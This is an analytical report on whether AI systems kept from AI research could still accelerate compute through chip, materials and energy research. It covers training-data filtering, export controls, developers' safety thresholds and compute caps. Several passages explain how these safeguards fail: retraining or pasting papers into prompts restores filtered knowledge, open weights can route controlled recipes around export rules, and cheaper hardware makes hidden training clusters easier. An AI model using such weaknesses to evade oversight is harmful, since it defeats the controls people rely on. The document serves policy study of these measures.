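The fusion magnet affects compute only through the electricity supply. For a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives 16 times the power. Similar magnets would improve medical scanners and particle accelerators, and a filter that blocks fusion research would miss a magnet designed for a scanner. A developer who blocked fusion research because data centres use electricity would also have to block research on solar cells and transmission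 lines.

Patell and Guest (2026) describe the same difficulty in a military setting in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They consider whether the United States could guarantee that its AI systems would never help it threaten another country's survival. Such a guarantee might have to cover every technology the systems help invent, and they warn that limits this broad could be "prohibitively costly" because they would also stop beneficial research. They do not estimate the cost, but the examples of the metal film and the interatomic potential support their warning.

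### Filters in biology and medicine

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether filtering training data can keep a model from learning about biological threats, a subject that experts had already defined. A language model extracted 6,178 keywords from 15,231 papers on the subject. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these keywords, or 8.42 per cent of the main training documents. The researchers then trained models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

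The main test had 868 multiple-choice questions, chosen so that a model could not easily guess the answer from the wording of the options. An unfiltered model scored 43.2 per cent and the strictly filtered one scored 34.7 per cent; guessing would give 25 per cent. The filter removed almost half of the model's advantage over guessing. In a harder version where the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

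The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities, although the filter was crude. On one test set, only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were about the forbidden subject. The keywords included "bioinformatics" and the name of an enzyme that laboratories use in routine genetic tests. A similar list for hardware would probably include "thin film" and "band gap", and would remove much of solid-state physics. The hardest question is where to draw the line for knowledge with both good and bad uses, and the researchers avoided it by adopting the definition in an existing benchmark. Nobody appears to have published such a benchmark for compute-relevant physics.

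The filter failed when the researchers supplied the missing facts. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A second method, called circuit breaking, retrains a finished model to disrupt its internal processing of a chosen subject. Models treated this way did badly even with the abstract in the prompt. But no defence held when the researchers retrained the model on the forbidden subject and also supplied the abstract. A user could likewise paste a paper on chip wiring into a prompt, so a developer who relies on filtering training data would also have to control what users upload and what the system can look up.

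Restoring filtered knowledge through retraining would be easier for hardware than for biology, because anyone can legally collect large numbers of semiconductor papers. In the biology work, the filtered models withstood 300 million tokens of retraining on threat-related text, and the researchers think an attacker's main obstacle would be finding enough good text. They cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the datasets and tests they used.

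Separating medicine from biology is a closer parallel to separating chips from physics. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text but kept biology text in the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they filtered individual tokens, the largest model predicted medical text so badly that an unfiltered model could match it with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, an unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth of the compute. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their performance in biology and had no noticeable effect on other sciences.

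This is good evidence that a filter can separate neighbouring fields. But the classifier that chose the tokens still misclassified about 11 per cent of them, and the filter quickly became less effective when Rathi and Radford deliberately added more errors. They expect difficulties with dual-use information and warn that much larger models might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. GPT-2, for instance, learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents.

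Developers can also train a model to be bad at a subject. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical text and, during the same training, repeatedly adjusted the model to predict such text worse. Bringing a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way up to the level of an unfiltered one took over 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. The method makes retraining harder, but the experiment did not test whether a model could work out the missing knowledge for itself.

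### Rederiving what a filter removed

*Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that filtering works on precise facts that come from a small set of documents. For example, someone who has read general biology could not deduce which mutations help a flu virus spread between mammals, and would have to look them up or do the experiment. Medicine also has many drug names, doses and symptoms that do not follow from cell biology.

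Results from biology and medicine probably overstate how well a filter would work for semiconductor physics, because semiconductor physics has no clear boundary with the rest of solid-state physics. A system that can model how electrons move through a metal can also work out why a thin copper wire conducts badly, and then search for metals with a shorter mean free path.

People have managed this kind of rederivation. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment, in which a few young physicists with no weapons experience tried to design an atomic bomb from public sources. They had a credible design in under three years.

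The evidence on AI is thin. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) discusses a suggestion by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to withhold general relativity from a system's training, give it only earlier observations, and see whether it arrives at similar principles. One developer has tried something similar with an earlier cut-off date. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a language model trained on pre-1900 text, then trained further to reason about observations that 19th-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect. A second card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, notes that the standard base model's training data included some text from after 1900, so the developer made a stricter version. Even a simple date filter can let later text through, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has derived something or read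 it.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) offers some reassurance. It tested a 20-billion-parameter model on pairs of competing explanations, some invented and some from the history of science, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's aether. The model had to pick the explanation that reinterpreted the existing theory. It was right 87 per cent of the time when it could see the real names and 48 per cent when the researchers disguised them, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model apparently remembered the history more than it reasoned about the physics, and a system that had never read the answer might do no better than chance.

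However, the model was small by current standards, and choosing between rival theories is harder than applying a known theory to a new metal. The model also still picked relativity every time, because the theory's central formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. No one appears to have run a more direct test, which would remove everything about chips from a model's training data, leave in solid-state physics, and ask the model to find a better conductor for very thin wires.

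### Laws that classify results by use

Governments have tried to separate dangerous results from ordinary science before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 imposed secrecy on all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is restricted from the moment somebody produces it, even if that person has no connection to the government. Officials can then release what they judge safe.

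The category proved too wide. Companies could not build nuclear power stations without the classified data, so in 1954 Congress opened much of it to private industry. In 1958 the United States and Britain declassified their research on magnetic fusion, the field where a stronger magnet would now be most useful.

Secrecy was also hard to enforce against people who worked things out for themselves. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter with similar information and the government dropped the case, so no appeal court ruled on whether the born secret rule was constitutional. The rule may still have slowed the spread of detailed designs, but its effect is hard to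 separate from that of controls on uranium and plutonium.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 restricts inventions case by case. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and issues a renewable order requiring the inventor to keep the invention secret for a year. More than 5,000 orders have been in force in recent years.

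Reviewing inventions one at a time restricts less ordinary science than closing a whole field, but it depends on reviewers recognising the dangerous use. They can also set the threshold badly. A 1971 list of technologies for review included solar cells more than 20 per cent efficient, which many rooftop panels now are. In 1978, secrecy orders on two encryption devices by civilian inventors drew public protests, and the government lifted both within months.

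Under both laws, as under the export rules that define controlled technology, how a result is treated depends partly on what people could do with it. An AI developer would have the advantage over the patent office of seeing every result first. But a system that produced thousands of results a day would need automated review, and predicting the uses of an interatomic potential would be as hard for software as it is for people.

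### Know-how that physics does not supply

The strongest argument that compute-relevant results can be separated from general physics is that knowing why a material works is different from being able to mass-produce it. Engineers find many of the settings in a fab's recipes by trial and error on particular machines, and physics textbooks don't contain them. By Drexler's reasoning, these settings are more like the vocabulary of a foreign language than a law of nature. An AI system that has never seen the recipes would have to repeat the experiments, and only a few firms have the factories to do so.

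Some of this know-how is tacit, meaning that skilled people use it without being able to write it all down. Intel responded with a policy called "Copy Exactly", under which a new factory reproduces the machines and procedures of an existing one, including details that nobody has shown to matter. The US nuclear weapons programme had a similar problem when it resumed production of Fogbank, a secret material in some warheads, in the 2000s. The new material had faults, and engineers eventually found that the original process had depended on an impurity that modern purification removed. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered.

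Excluding production know-how from training data would do little harm to ordinary science. Chipmakers keep their recipes secret, so a developer would mainly have to refuse their private data. The developer could also leave out processor architecture, Verilog and chip layout, which battery chemists and astronomers rarely need. Sensor designers would lose some useful help, but the training data would still cover the physics.

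Such an exclusion would also block better process control and new chips on existing processes, the improvements that reach running computers soonest. Research on new materials for wiring and transistors is much harder to separate from general physics, but its results take far longer to reach a chip. A developer could therefore exclude the hardware research that takes effect soonest and keep most of the science.

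The barrier weakens if the system can run experiments. The algorithms in Lam Research's etching game had no knowledge of etching, but an engineer's early results were enough to make up for that. A fab that connected the system to its machines would supply such results every day, so the exclusion would have to cover the fab's measurements as well as its documents.

It also would not stop chipmakers from using what the system publishes. If the system finds an excellent metal film for sensors, TSMC's engineers can read the paper and apply their own know-how. They would still need years of development to get the film into a chip, and the system could not help them shorten that work.

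## Export controls on chip design software and AI-generated know-how

US export rules already work somewhat like a release filter for chip technology. They cover design software and manufacturing know-how as well as chips, and a company may need a licence before it shares any of these with people in China and some other countries. The rules could keep chip improvements made by an AI system in California from foreign competitors, but they do not stop the system from making those improvements for American AI developers. They are also poorly suited to know-how that an AI system works out from public papers.

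### Rules that cover knowledge

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled items and gives each type a code. The first digit stands for the field (3 is electronics, 4 is computers) and the letter for the kind of item. D means software, and E means "technology", the information needed to develop, produce or use something.

| Code | What it covers |
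|---|---|
| 3D006 | EDA software specially designed for chips with gate-all-around transistors |
| 3D991, 3E991 | Less sensitive electronics software and technology, including many EDA tools |
| 3E001 | Technology for developing or producing the more sensitive chips, materials and chip-making machines |
| 3E003.h | Technology for making gallium oxide wafers for electronic components |
| 4E091 (removed in November 2026) | Weights of the largest AI models that developers keep private |

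Whether an exporter needs a licence for a listed item depends on the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover everything in the United States, American items anywhere, and some foreign items. The foreign items include certain "direct products", which are items made with particular American technology or software. For example, if a Chinese company uses American EDA tools to design an advanced AI chip, the company's layout file can fall under US law.

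BIS's *Deemed Exports* also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A conversation, a document or a look at a machine counts as a release if it reveals the technology. An American chipmaker might need a licence to show an etching recipe to a Chinese engineer at its factory in Oregon. Permanent residents and people with protected status, such as refugees, are exempt. The rule covers source code but not compiled programs, so the engineer could run an EDA tool without being allowed to read its source code.

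Two exemptions keep most science outside these rules. One covers published information, which includes anything on an open website, in a public library or at a conference anyone can attend. The other covers fundamental research, whose results the researchers intend to publish and are free to. According to BIS, this exemption applies even to joint work with companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations with special licence requirements. It ends if the researchers or their employer later decide to keep a result private, so a recipe that was exempt while a team planned to publish it can become controlled.

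### EDA software from 2022 to 2026

In August 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a control, effective 14 October 2022, on electronic design automation (EDA) software for gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors the gate surrounds the channel on every side, which gives it better control of the current. Manufacturers need this design for processes of about 3 nanometres and below. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their export controls, had agreed on the measure in December 2021.

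The control covers software specially designed to turn a logic description into a layout, or to optimise power or timing, for chips with gate-all-around transistors. BIS admitted in *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) that it can be hard to tell which tools qualify, because EDA suppliers do not make a separate product for each type of chip and the details are often trade secrets. It asked the industry which features mattered most for gate-all-around designs. The immediate effect was probably small, because Samsung had begun the first mass production of such chips only in June 2022. The rule also meant that more foreign investors had to notify the US government before buying into American technology companies, as Cleary Gottlieb's *New Export Controls on Semiconductor and Gas Turbine Engine Technologies* (2022) explains.

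In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to software keys, the codes that let customers use a program or renew their right to use it. If BIS imposes a licence requirement on a tool after a customer has installed it, the supplier needs a licence to send a new key. The customer could then lose access to the tool when its current key expires.

The broadest restriction came in May 2025, when BIS sent letters to Cadence, Siemens and Synopsys. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), Cadence now needed a licence to supply EDA software or technology under codes 3D991 and 3E991 if any party to the transaction was in China, or if the user was a Chinese military user elsewhere. Wccftech's *Trump Administration Removes Chip Design Software Restrictions On China* reports that Synopsys suspended its financial forecasts.

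BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July, 40 days after the date on those sent to Cadence and Siemens. Synopsys (2025) said it was working to restore access to its products in China, and Cadence made a similar statement, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025). Siemens had already resumed sales and support, according to Ma and Zhong (2025), in *US lifts chip design export curbs on China*. Tom's Hardware's *White House lifts chip design export ban on China* describes the withdrawal as a trade for rare earth materials. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, also thought the restriction looked more like a negotiating tactic than a lasting policy.

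BIS does not appear to have introduced another EDA-specific control by December 2026, but it has made it harder for some designers to get their chips made, even if they have the best EDA tools. Under existing rules, a factory that makes an advanced logic chip for a designer without special status must presume that the chip is a controlled data-centre chip. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gave these factories fewer ways to rebut this presumption. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for designers based outside Taiwan and certain allied countries, including Israeli companies, unless BIS has already approved them.

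Other governments have concentrated on manufacturing equipment. Japan added immersion lithography and other advanced chip-making machines to its control list in July 2023, and BIS dates the equivalent Dutch listing to September 2024. The Dutch rules also cover related software and technology, so ASML may need a licence to send a customer technical instructions as well as a machine. China also controls know-how, and in December 2023 it banned exports of the technology for making rare-earth magnets. More recently, its commerce ministry said it would add 40 AI, biotechnology and solar products to a list that requires registration before export, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*.

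### The control on model weights

In January 2025 BIS created code 4E091 for the weights of AI models, the numbers a model learns during training. The code was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and models. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, unless the developer had published the weights. The 100-megawatt data centre in the earlier example would take about 36 days to do that much computation. BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreigners trained on controlled American chips, including weights produced by fine-tuning existing models.

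Companies did not have to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that nobody ever enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so the rule offers no evidence about whether a control on model weights would work.

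The export control code would probably have missed many narrow systems, because it was based on the amount of computation used to train a model and not on what the model could do. A system trained only on chip design with 10²⁵ FLOP would have been below the threshold even if it designed chips better than any larger model.

### A recipe worked out from public papers

The part of the regulations that defines their scope has no special provision for AI-generated technology. The answers in this case and the next two are therefore inferences from the general rules, and BIS or a court might disagree.

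Suppose an American company trains a model on published papers, and the model produces a recipe for making gallium oxide wafers. The recipe falls under export control code 3E003.h, which classifies information by what it is for, regardless of who or what discovered it. Because the recipe is in the United States, US rules apply unless it qualifies for an exemption. The same reasoning would apply to a recipe for an advanced AI chip.

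If every step of the recipe appears in the papers, the company has a good argument that the recipe is published information. If the model worked out a new temperature or gas flow, the argument is much weaker, because publishing the training data does not publish everything someone can deduce from it. The research exemption would apply only if the work counted as fundamental research and the company meant to publish the result.

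The company could generally publish the recipe on an open website without a licence, even though laboratories in China could then download it. But it would need a licence to email the unpublished recipe to one of those laboratories.

The company might instead let people use the model online. If a user in Shanghai asks for the recipe and a server in Virginia sends it, the company is probably the exporter, even though no employee read the answer. BIS can impose civil penalties even on exporters who did not know they were breaking the rules. The company would therefore have to screen the model's answers, but the control list describes categories of technology and contains no recipes to compare the answers with.

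The result changes if the company publishes the model's weights. A user in Shanghai could download them and generate the recipe on a local computer. The American company would have released only a public file, and the recipe would first exist in China, so probably nobody would have exported it. A restricted system with open weights could therefore spread controlled know-how without anyone needing a licence.

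### A model trained on private recipes

Suppose an American equipment maker trains a model on its confidential etching recipes, which fall under code 3E001. Training the model inside the United States is not an export if no foreign employee sees the recipes, because a deemed export requires a foreign person to receive the technology. The exemptions for published information and fundamental research don't apply, since the company keeps the recipes secret.

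If the company sends the weights to an office abroad, whether it is exporting controlled technology depends on what they contain. A model that can recite the recipes is much like a compressed copy of them, so sending it would count as such an export, even though weights no longer have their own export-control code. The case is less clear if the model has learned only general patterns that help it choose good settings. The company could ask the model for its recipes before sending it, but failing to extract one would not prove that nobody else could.

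The company could also keep the weights at home and let engineers abroad send questions. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that companies renting out computing capacity were "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". That reasoning would not help if an answer contained a controlled recipe, because the company would be sending technology abroad just as if an employee had typed the answer.

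An older definition of "release" in the regulations was a closer parallel to a trained model working abroad. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defined the term to include applying "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" to situations abroad. BIS replaced this definition in 2016, and the current one covers only inspections and oral or written exchanges that reveal technology. If a model adjusts an etching machine abroad without showing anyone the settings, there may be no release to a person. But the company would still have sent either the weights or the settings across the border.

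Foreign technology that draws on controlled American technology is generally outside US rules if the American part makes up no more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for destinations such as Iran. But there is no accepted way to calculate how much of a model's value comes from particular training documents. Suppose a Korean chipmaker trains a model on a mixture of its own recipes and controlled American ones, then sends the model to its factory in China. The American recipes might be 5 per cent of the text but the source of most of the useful advice, so the chipmaker and BIS could reach very different figures for the American share.

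### A design tool written abroad

In the third case, a company in Shenzhen runs a published AI model on its own computers. An agent built on that model uses public papers and open-source code to write EDA software for gate-all-around transistors. The software matches the description in code 3D006, but it did not originate in the United States and nobody has sent it from there. It would probably be outside US rules, so the company could use it freely.

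The answer could change if the agent worked from a stolen manual containing controlled American technology, because the tool might then be a direct product of that technology. It would almost certainly change if the agent ran on a server in the United States, because the operator would be sending controlled software to China and would need a licence. The location of the server would therefore largely decide the case, even if the agent wrote the same program in both places.

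BIS has started to restrict remote access to chips. Under the November 2026 rule, suppliers need a licence for advanced chips that they know will go to a data centre providing significant computing to Chinese-headquartered companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for significant computing at 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip speed. That equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. A design agent could run on far fewer, so the threshold mainly affects companies that want to train large models.

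Even if the Shenzhen company wrote its own design tool, its chips could still fall under US rules. Those rules can cover a foreign-made AI chip if it was designed with American software or if the factory that makes it uses equipment based on American technology. TSMC's factories use such equipment, so the rules would still cover a chip that TSMC made for the company.

### Whether the controls can last

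Supporters of the controls can point out that China still depended heavily on foreign EDA tools in 2025. Cadence, Siemens and Synopsys together had more than 70 per cent of the Chinese market that July, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025). Tom's Hardware considered their tools far more versatile than Chinese ones. Trivium China expected the May letters to do disproportionate damage if they stayed in force. The letters did not last long enough to show how quickly Chinese designers could have changed suppliers.

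Design tools for advanced chips are also hard to replace because they depend on information from factories. Each manufacturer gives designers a process design kit, which describes its transistors and layout rules. An AI agent could write a good layout program from public research, but it could not deduce a factory's confidential measurements. Much of the tacit skill of running a fab is equally hard to learn from papers. If a new tool miscalculates a signal's timing, the designer may not find out until the factory has made an expensive set of masks and the chip has failed.

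Capable AI models could gradually reduce this advantage. Verkor's agent produced a complete processor layout with open-source tools, which qualify as published software and are available to anyone. A Chinese company could give a similar agent Chinese tools and models. In 2023 Huawei said it and its partners had developed EDA tools for processes of 14 nanometres and above. The same year, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that their AI had designed a processor in under five hours, and that it performed similarly to an Intel 486 from around 1990. They have since claimed much faster designs.

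The systems behind these results are still far from replacing commercial EDA tools for the most advanced chips. Most design agents operate existing EDA software rather than write their own. Better agents could therefore make Cadence's and Synopsys's tools more valuable for now, since customers could produce more designs with each licence.

AI may weaken the export control on software for gate-all-around transistors before it can replace a whole set of design tools. BIS found it difficult to say which software is specially designed for these transistors. A supplier could sell a general layout tool that needs no licence, and the customer's AI agent could then add the missing features. The customer would still need factory data to check that the features worked, so access to factories is the harder obstacle.

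## Hardware research in developers' safety thresholds and proposed agreements

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a safety policy with a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. None of the thresholds clearly covers a system that only improves chips, materials or power supply. Proposals to limit compute directly would cover the hardware route in principle, but better hardware makes such limits easier to evade.

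### What counts as speeding up AI research

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks "AI Self-improvement", a system's ability "to accelerate AI research". A model reaches the High level if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can carry out AI research without people. OpenAI would look for a superhuman research agent, or for a model that produces a new generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. It would then halt development until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

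The definition does not mention chip design, materials or energy. AI-designed chips could in principle bring forward a new generation of models, but hardware alone is very unlikely to trigger the threshold. OpenAI's example of a Critical pace is one generation every four weeks, and a new chip takes about a year to get from tape-out to customers.

OpenAI also has criteria for adding new categories, and the hardware route would probably fail the one requiring that the harm be immediate, or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. A better chip does no harm by itself, and people have years to respond as it spreads. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework because of cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*.

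Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to covering hardware. It sets a threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The threshold applies to fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as "energy, robotics, weapons development, and AI itself". Chip research fits that description as well as energy does. For now, Anthropic evaluates its models against this threshold only for AI research, which it considers easier to assess and which could quickly lead to the other threats.

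Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reached twice its usual pace and automated research or engineering was plausibly a large part of the reason. The policy contrasts automation with "other factors, such as increased headcount, compute, or general productivity". It is unclear whether Anthropic would classify progress from AI-designed chips as the result of automated engineering or of extra compute.

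Even on the broader reading, hardware would have to improve enormously to meet the test. Anthropic clarified the wording in April 2026 because readers could confuse doubling the pace of AI progress with doubling researchers' productivity. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which raises effective compute ninefold. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, which raises effective compute 81-fold. If algorithmic efficiency still only tripled that year, compute would have to grow 27-fold.

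If a restricted system instead raised hardware progress from 1.5-fold to twofold a year, compute would grow fourfold a year rather than threefold, and effective compute twelvefold rather than ninefold. On a logarithmic scale, that growth would be 13 per cent faster, well short of the 100 per cent the test requires.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has an acceleration level and an automation level for machine learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use in AI development has made progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it can do, at similar cost, the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI capabilities". Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, so a broad reading of either level could include chip design. But the framework lists both levels under machine learning, and AlphaChip may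 reduce wiring by only a few per cent, which is far too little to count as a substantial acceleration.

The precautions attached to these thresholds are also poorly suited to the hardware route. All three companies focus on preventing the theft and misuse of powerful models and on keeping the models under human control. These precautions would not stop a developer from selling a chip designed by a well-controlled system.

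### What the companies test

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers misuse involving weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation. In a separate assessment of machine learning research, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. None of the headings for these assessments refers to chip design, materials or energy. Google could include a chip task in its tests of AI research, but unless it reported the result separately, outsiders could not tell whether AI was speeding up hardware research.

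AI is already helping Google use its hardware more efficiently. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that a team of Argon agents reduced memory use across the company's data centres, freeing more than 300 tebibytes, about the memory of 165 servers with two terabytes each. This was a software improvement and may well be tiny compared with Google's total memory, but it has the same effect as buying more memory chips.

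OpenAI has proposed international standards that could fill part of the gap. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company saying that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today". According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), OpenAI wants countries to agree on how to measure progress towards it and when to require an immediate review. Governments would decide whether to put the standards into law, and OpenAI does not intend them as a licensing system.

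Those measurements could include the time AI saves in chip design. OpenAI is well placed to supply such figures, since it used AI to help design its own accelerator. But measurements would serve only as a warning, and someone would still have to decide how much acceleration is too much.

### How better chips weaken a cap

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, propose limiting compute itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The ban would stop training well below today's frontier. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the 100-megawatt data centre in the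 earlier example would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under nine hours.

To enforce this, the coalition would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones, using purchase records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A limit on spending or on the number of chips allows more computation as chips improve, but a cap on FLOP does not, because each operation counts the same on any chip. Suppose an H100 peaks at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieves 40 per cent of that in training. Sixteen H100s would then need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

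Suppose the rule allowed any 16 chips, or any cluster costing up to $500,000, and chip performance rose while the price per chip stayed the same. The table shows how long the largest permitted cluster would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Years after the rule begins | Hardware improves 1.5× a year | Hardware improves 2× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 5 | 8 months | 8 weeks |
| 10 | 1 month | 2 days |

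In about seven years, at the usual pace of improvement of 1.5 times a year, an unmonitored cluster could complete a forbidden run within 100 days. If a restricted system raised the pace to 2 times a year, it could do so in about four years.

Scher and colleagues avoid this weakness by counting in H100-equivalents, so a chip that is twice as fast uses twice as much of the allowance. But hardware progress still makes cheating cheaper. A secret cluster that could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days would need about 290 H100-equivalents, which would have cost roughly $9 million in 2025. Ten years later, the same capacity would cost about $160,000 at the usual pace of hardware progress and $9,000 at the faster pace.

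Scher and colleagues think verification is practical partly because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier developers need thousands of them. They warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that AI hardware will spread and supply bottlenecks will ease. The coalition could lower its thresholds over time, but inspectors would eventually have to monitor machines owned by ordinary laboratories and film studios, which would make the agreement much harder to defend politically.

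A training cap also does not cover the compute used to run finished models. The agreement would let people keep using existing AI, so better chips could still get more out of permitted models even if every country obeyed the cap.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, mainly work on better algorithms, and research that would make their proposed agreement harder to verify. They want the ban to be as narrow as possible. It would probably cover chip research that made AI hardware impossible to track, for example by letting small workshops produce accelerators. Work on a more efficient TSMC chip would probably be allowed because the coalition could still track the chip, and a study of how thin metals conduct would be even less likely to be banned.

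The coalition would itself need some hardware research. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips to monitor their use. Scher and colleagues want to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that could do more of this monitoring, allowing more uses with fewer inspections. A restricted AI system that understood semiconductors could help design these mechanisms. Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but acknowledge the political will does not exist.

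### Four ways to handle a restricted science system

A developer could forbid its AI system from doing semiconductor research as well as machine learning research, have people vet the system's hardware results, or accept the compute those results add. Governments could also limit compute directly.

Excluding semiconductor work has the advantage that nobody has to recognise a dangerous result, because the restriction applies before any result exists. If it covered only chip design and factory data, it would also leave most physics research untouched. But it would apply to only one system, while general models elsewhere continued to help design chips. Anthropic makes a similar point about safety measures in general, warning that if one company pauses alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A developer might therefore give up useful research without noticeably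 slowing the growth of compute.

Vetting would preserve more of the science, because reviewers could release a better battery material while holding back a better transistor. They could also weigh each invention's benefits before anyone built it. However, they would have no agreed standard to apply, because none of the three companies has said how much AI-driven hardware progress would be too much. Reviewers who worked for a company that sells or uses accelerators would also have a strong reason to approve a faster chip. Vetting would be more credible if the reviewers were independent and could block publication.

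The best argument for limiting compute directly is that the limit works regardless of where an improvement comes from. Inspectors can count chips without predicting which discovery in physics will matter. But no developer can impose such a limit on its rivals, and even a national government would gain little by acting alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company might catch up only about six months into an American pause. A lasting limit would also need increasingly intrusive monitoring as hardware improved.

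Accepting the gain in AI capability from hardware research is easiest to defend while it is small, because compute is growing quickly anyway. Restricted systems could also produce better medicines and cheaper energy. Cheaper hardware would make safety precautions such as monitoring easier to afford. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a compute overhead of about 20 per cent.

But the gain may not stay small. If AI took over most chip research, past returns on that research suggest that progress could keep accelerating, and nobody can recall chips already sold. A developer that accepts the gain today needs a way to notice when it starts to grow, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't include any measure of AI's contribution to chip design in their thresholds.
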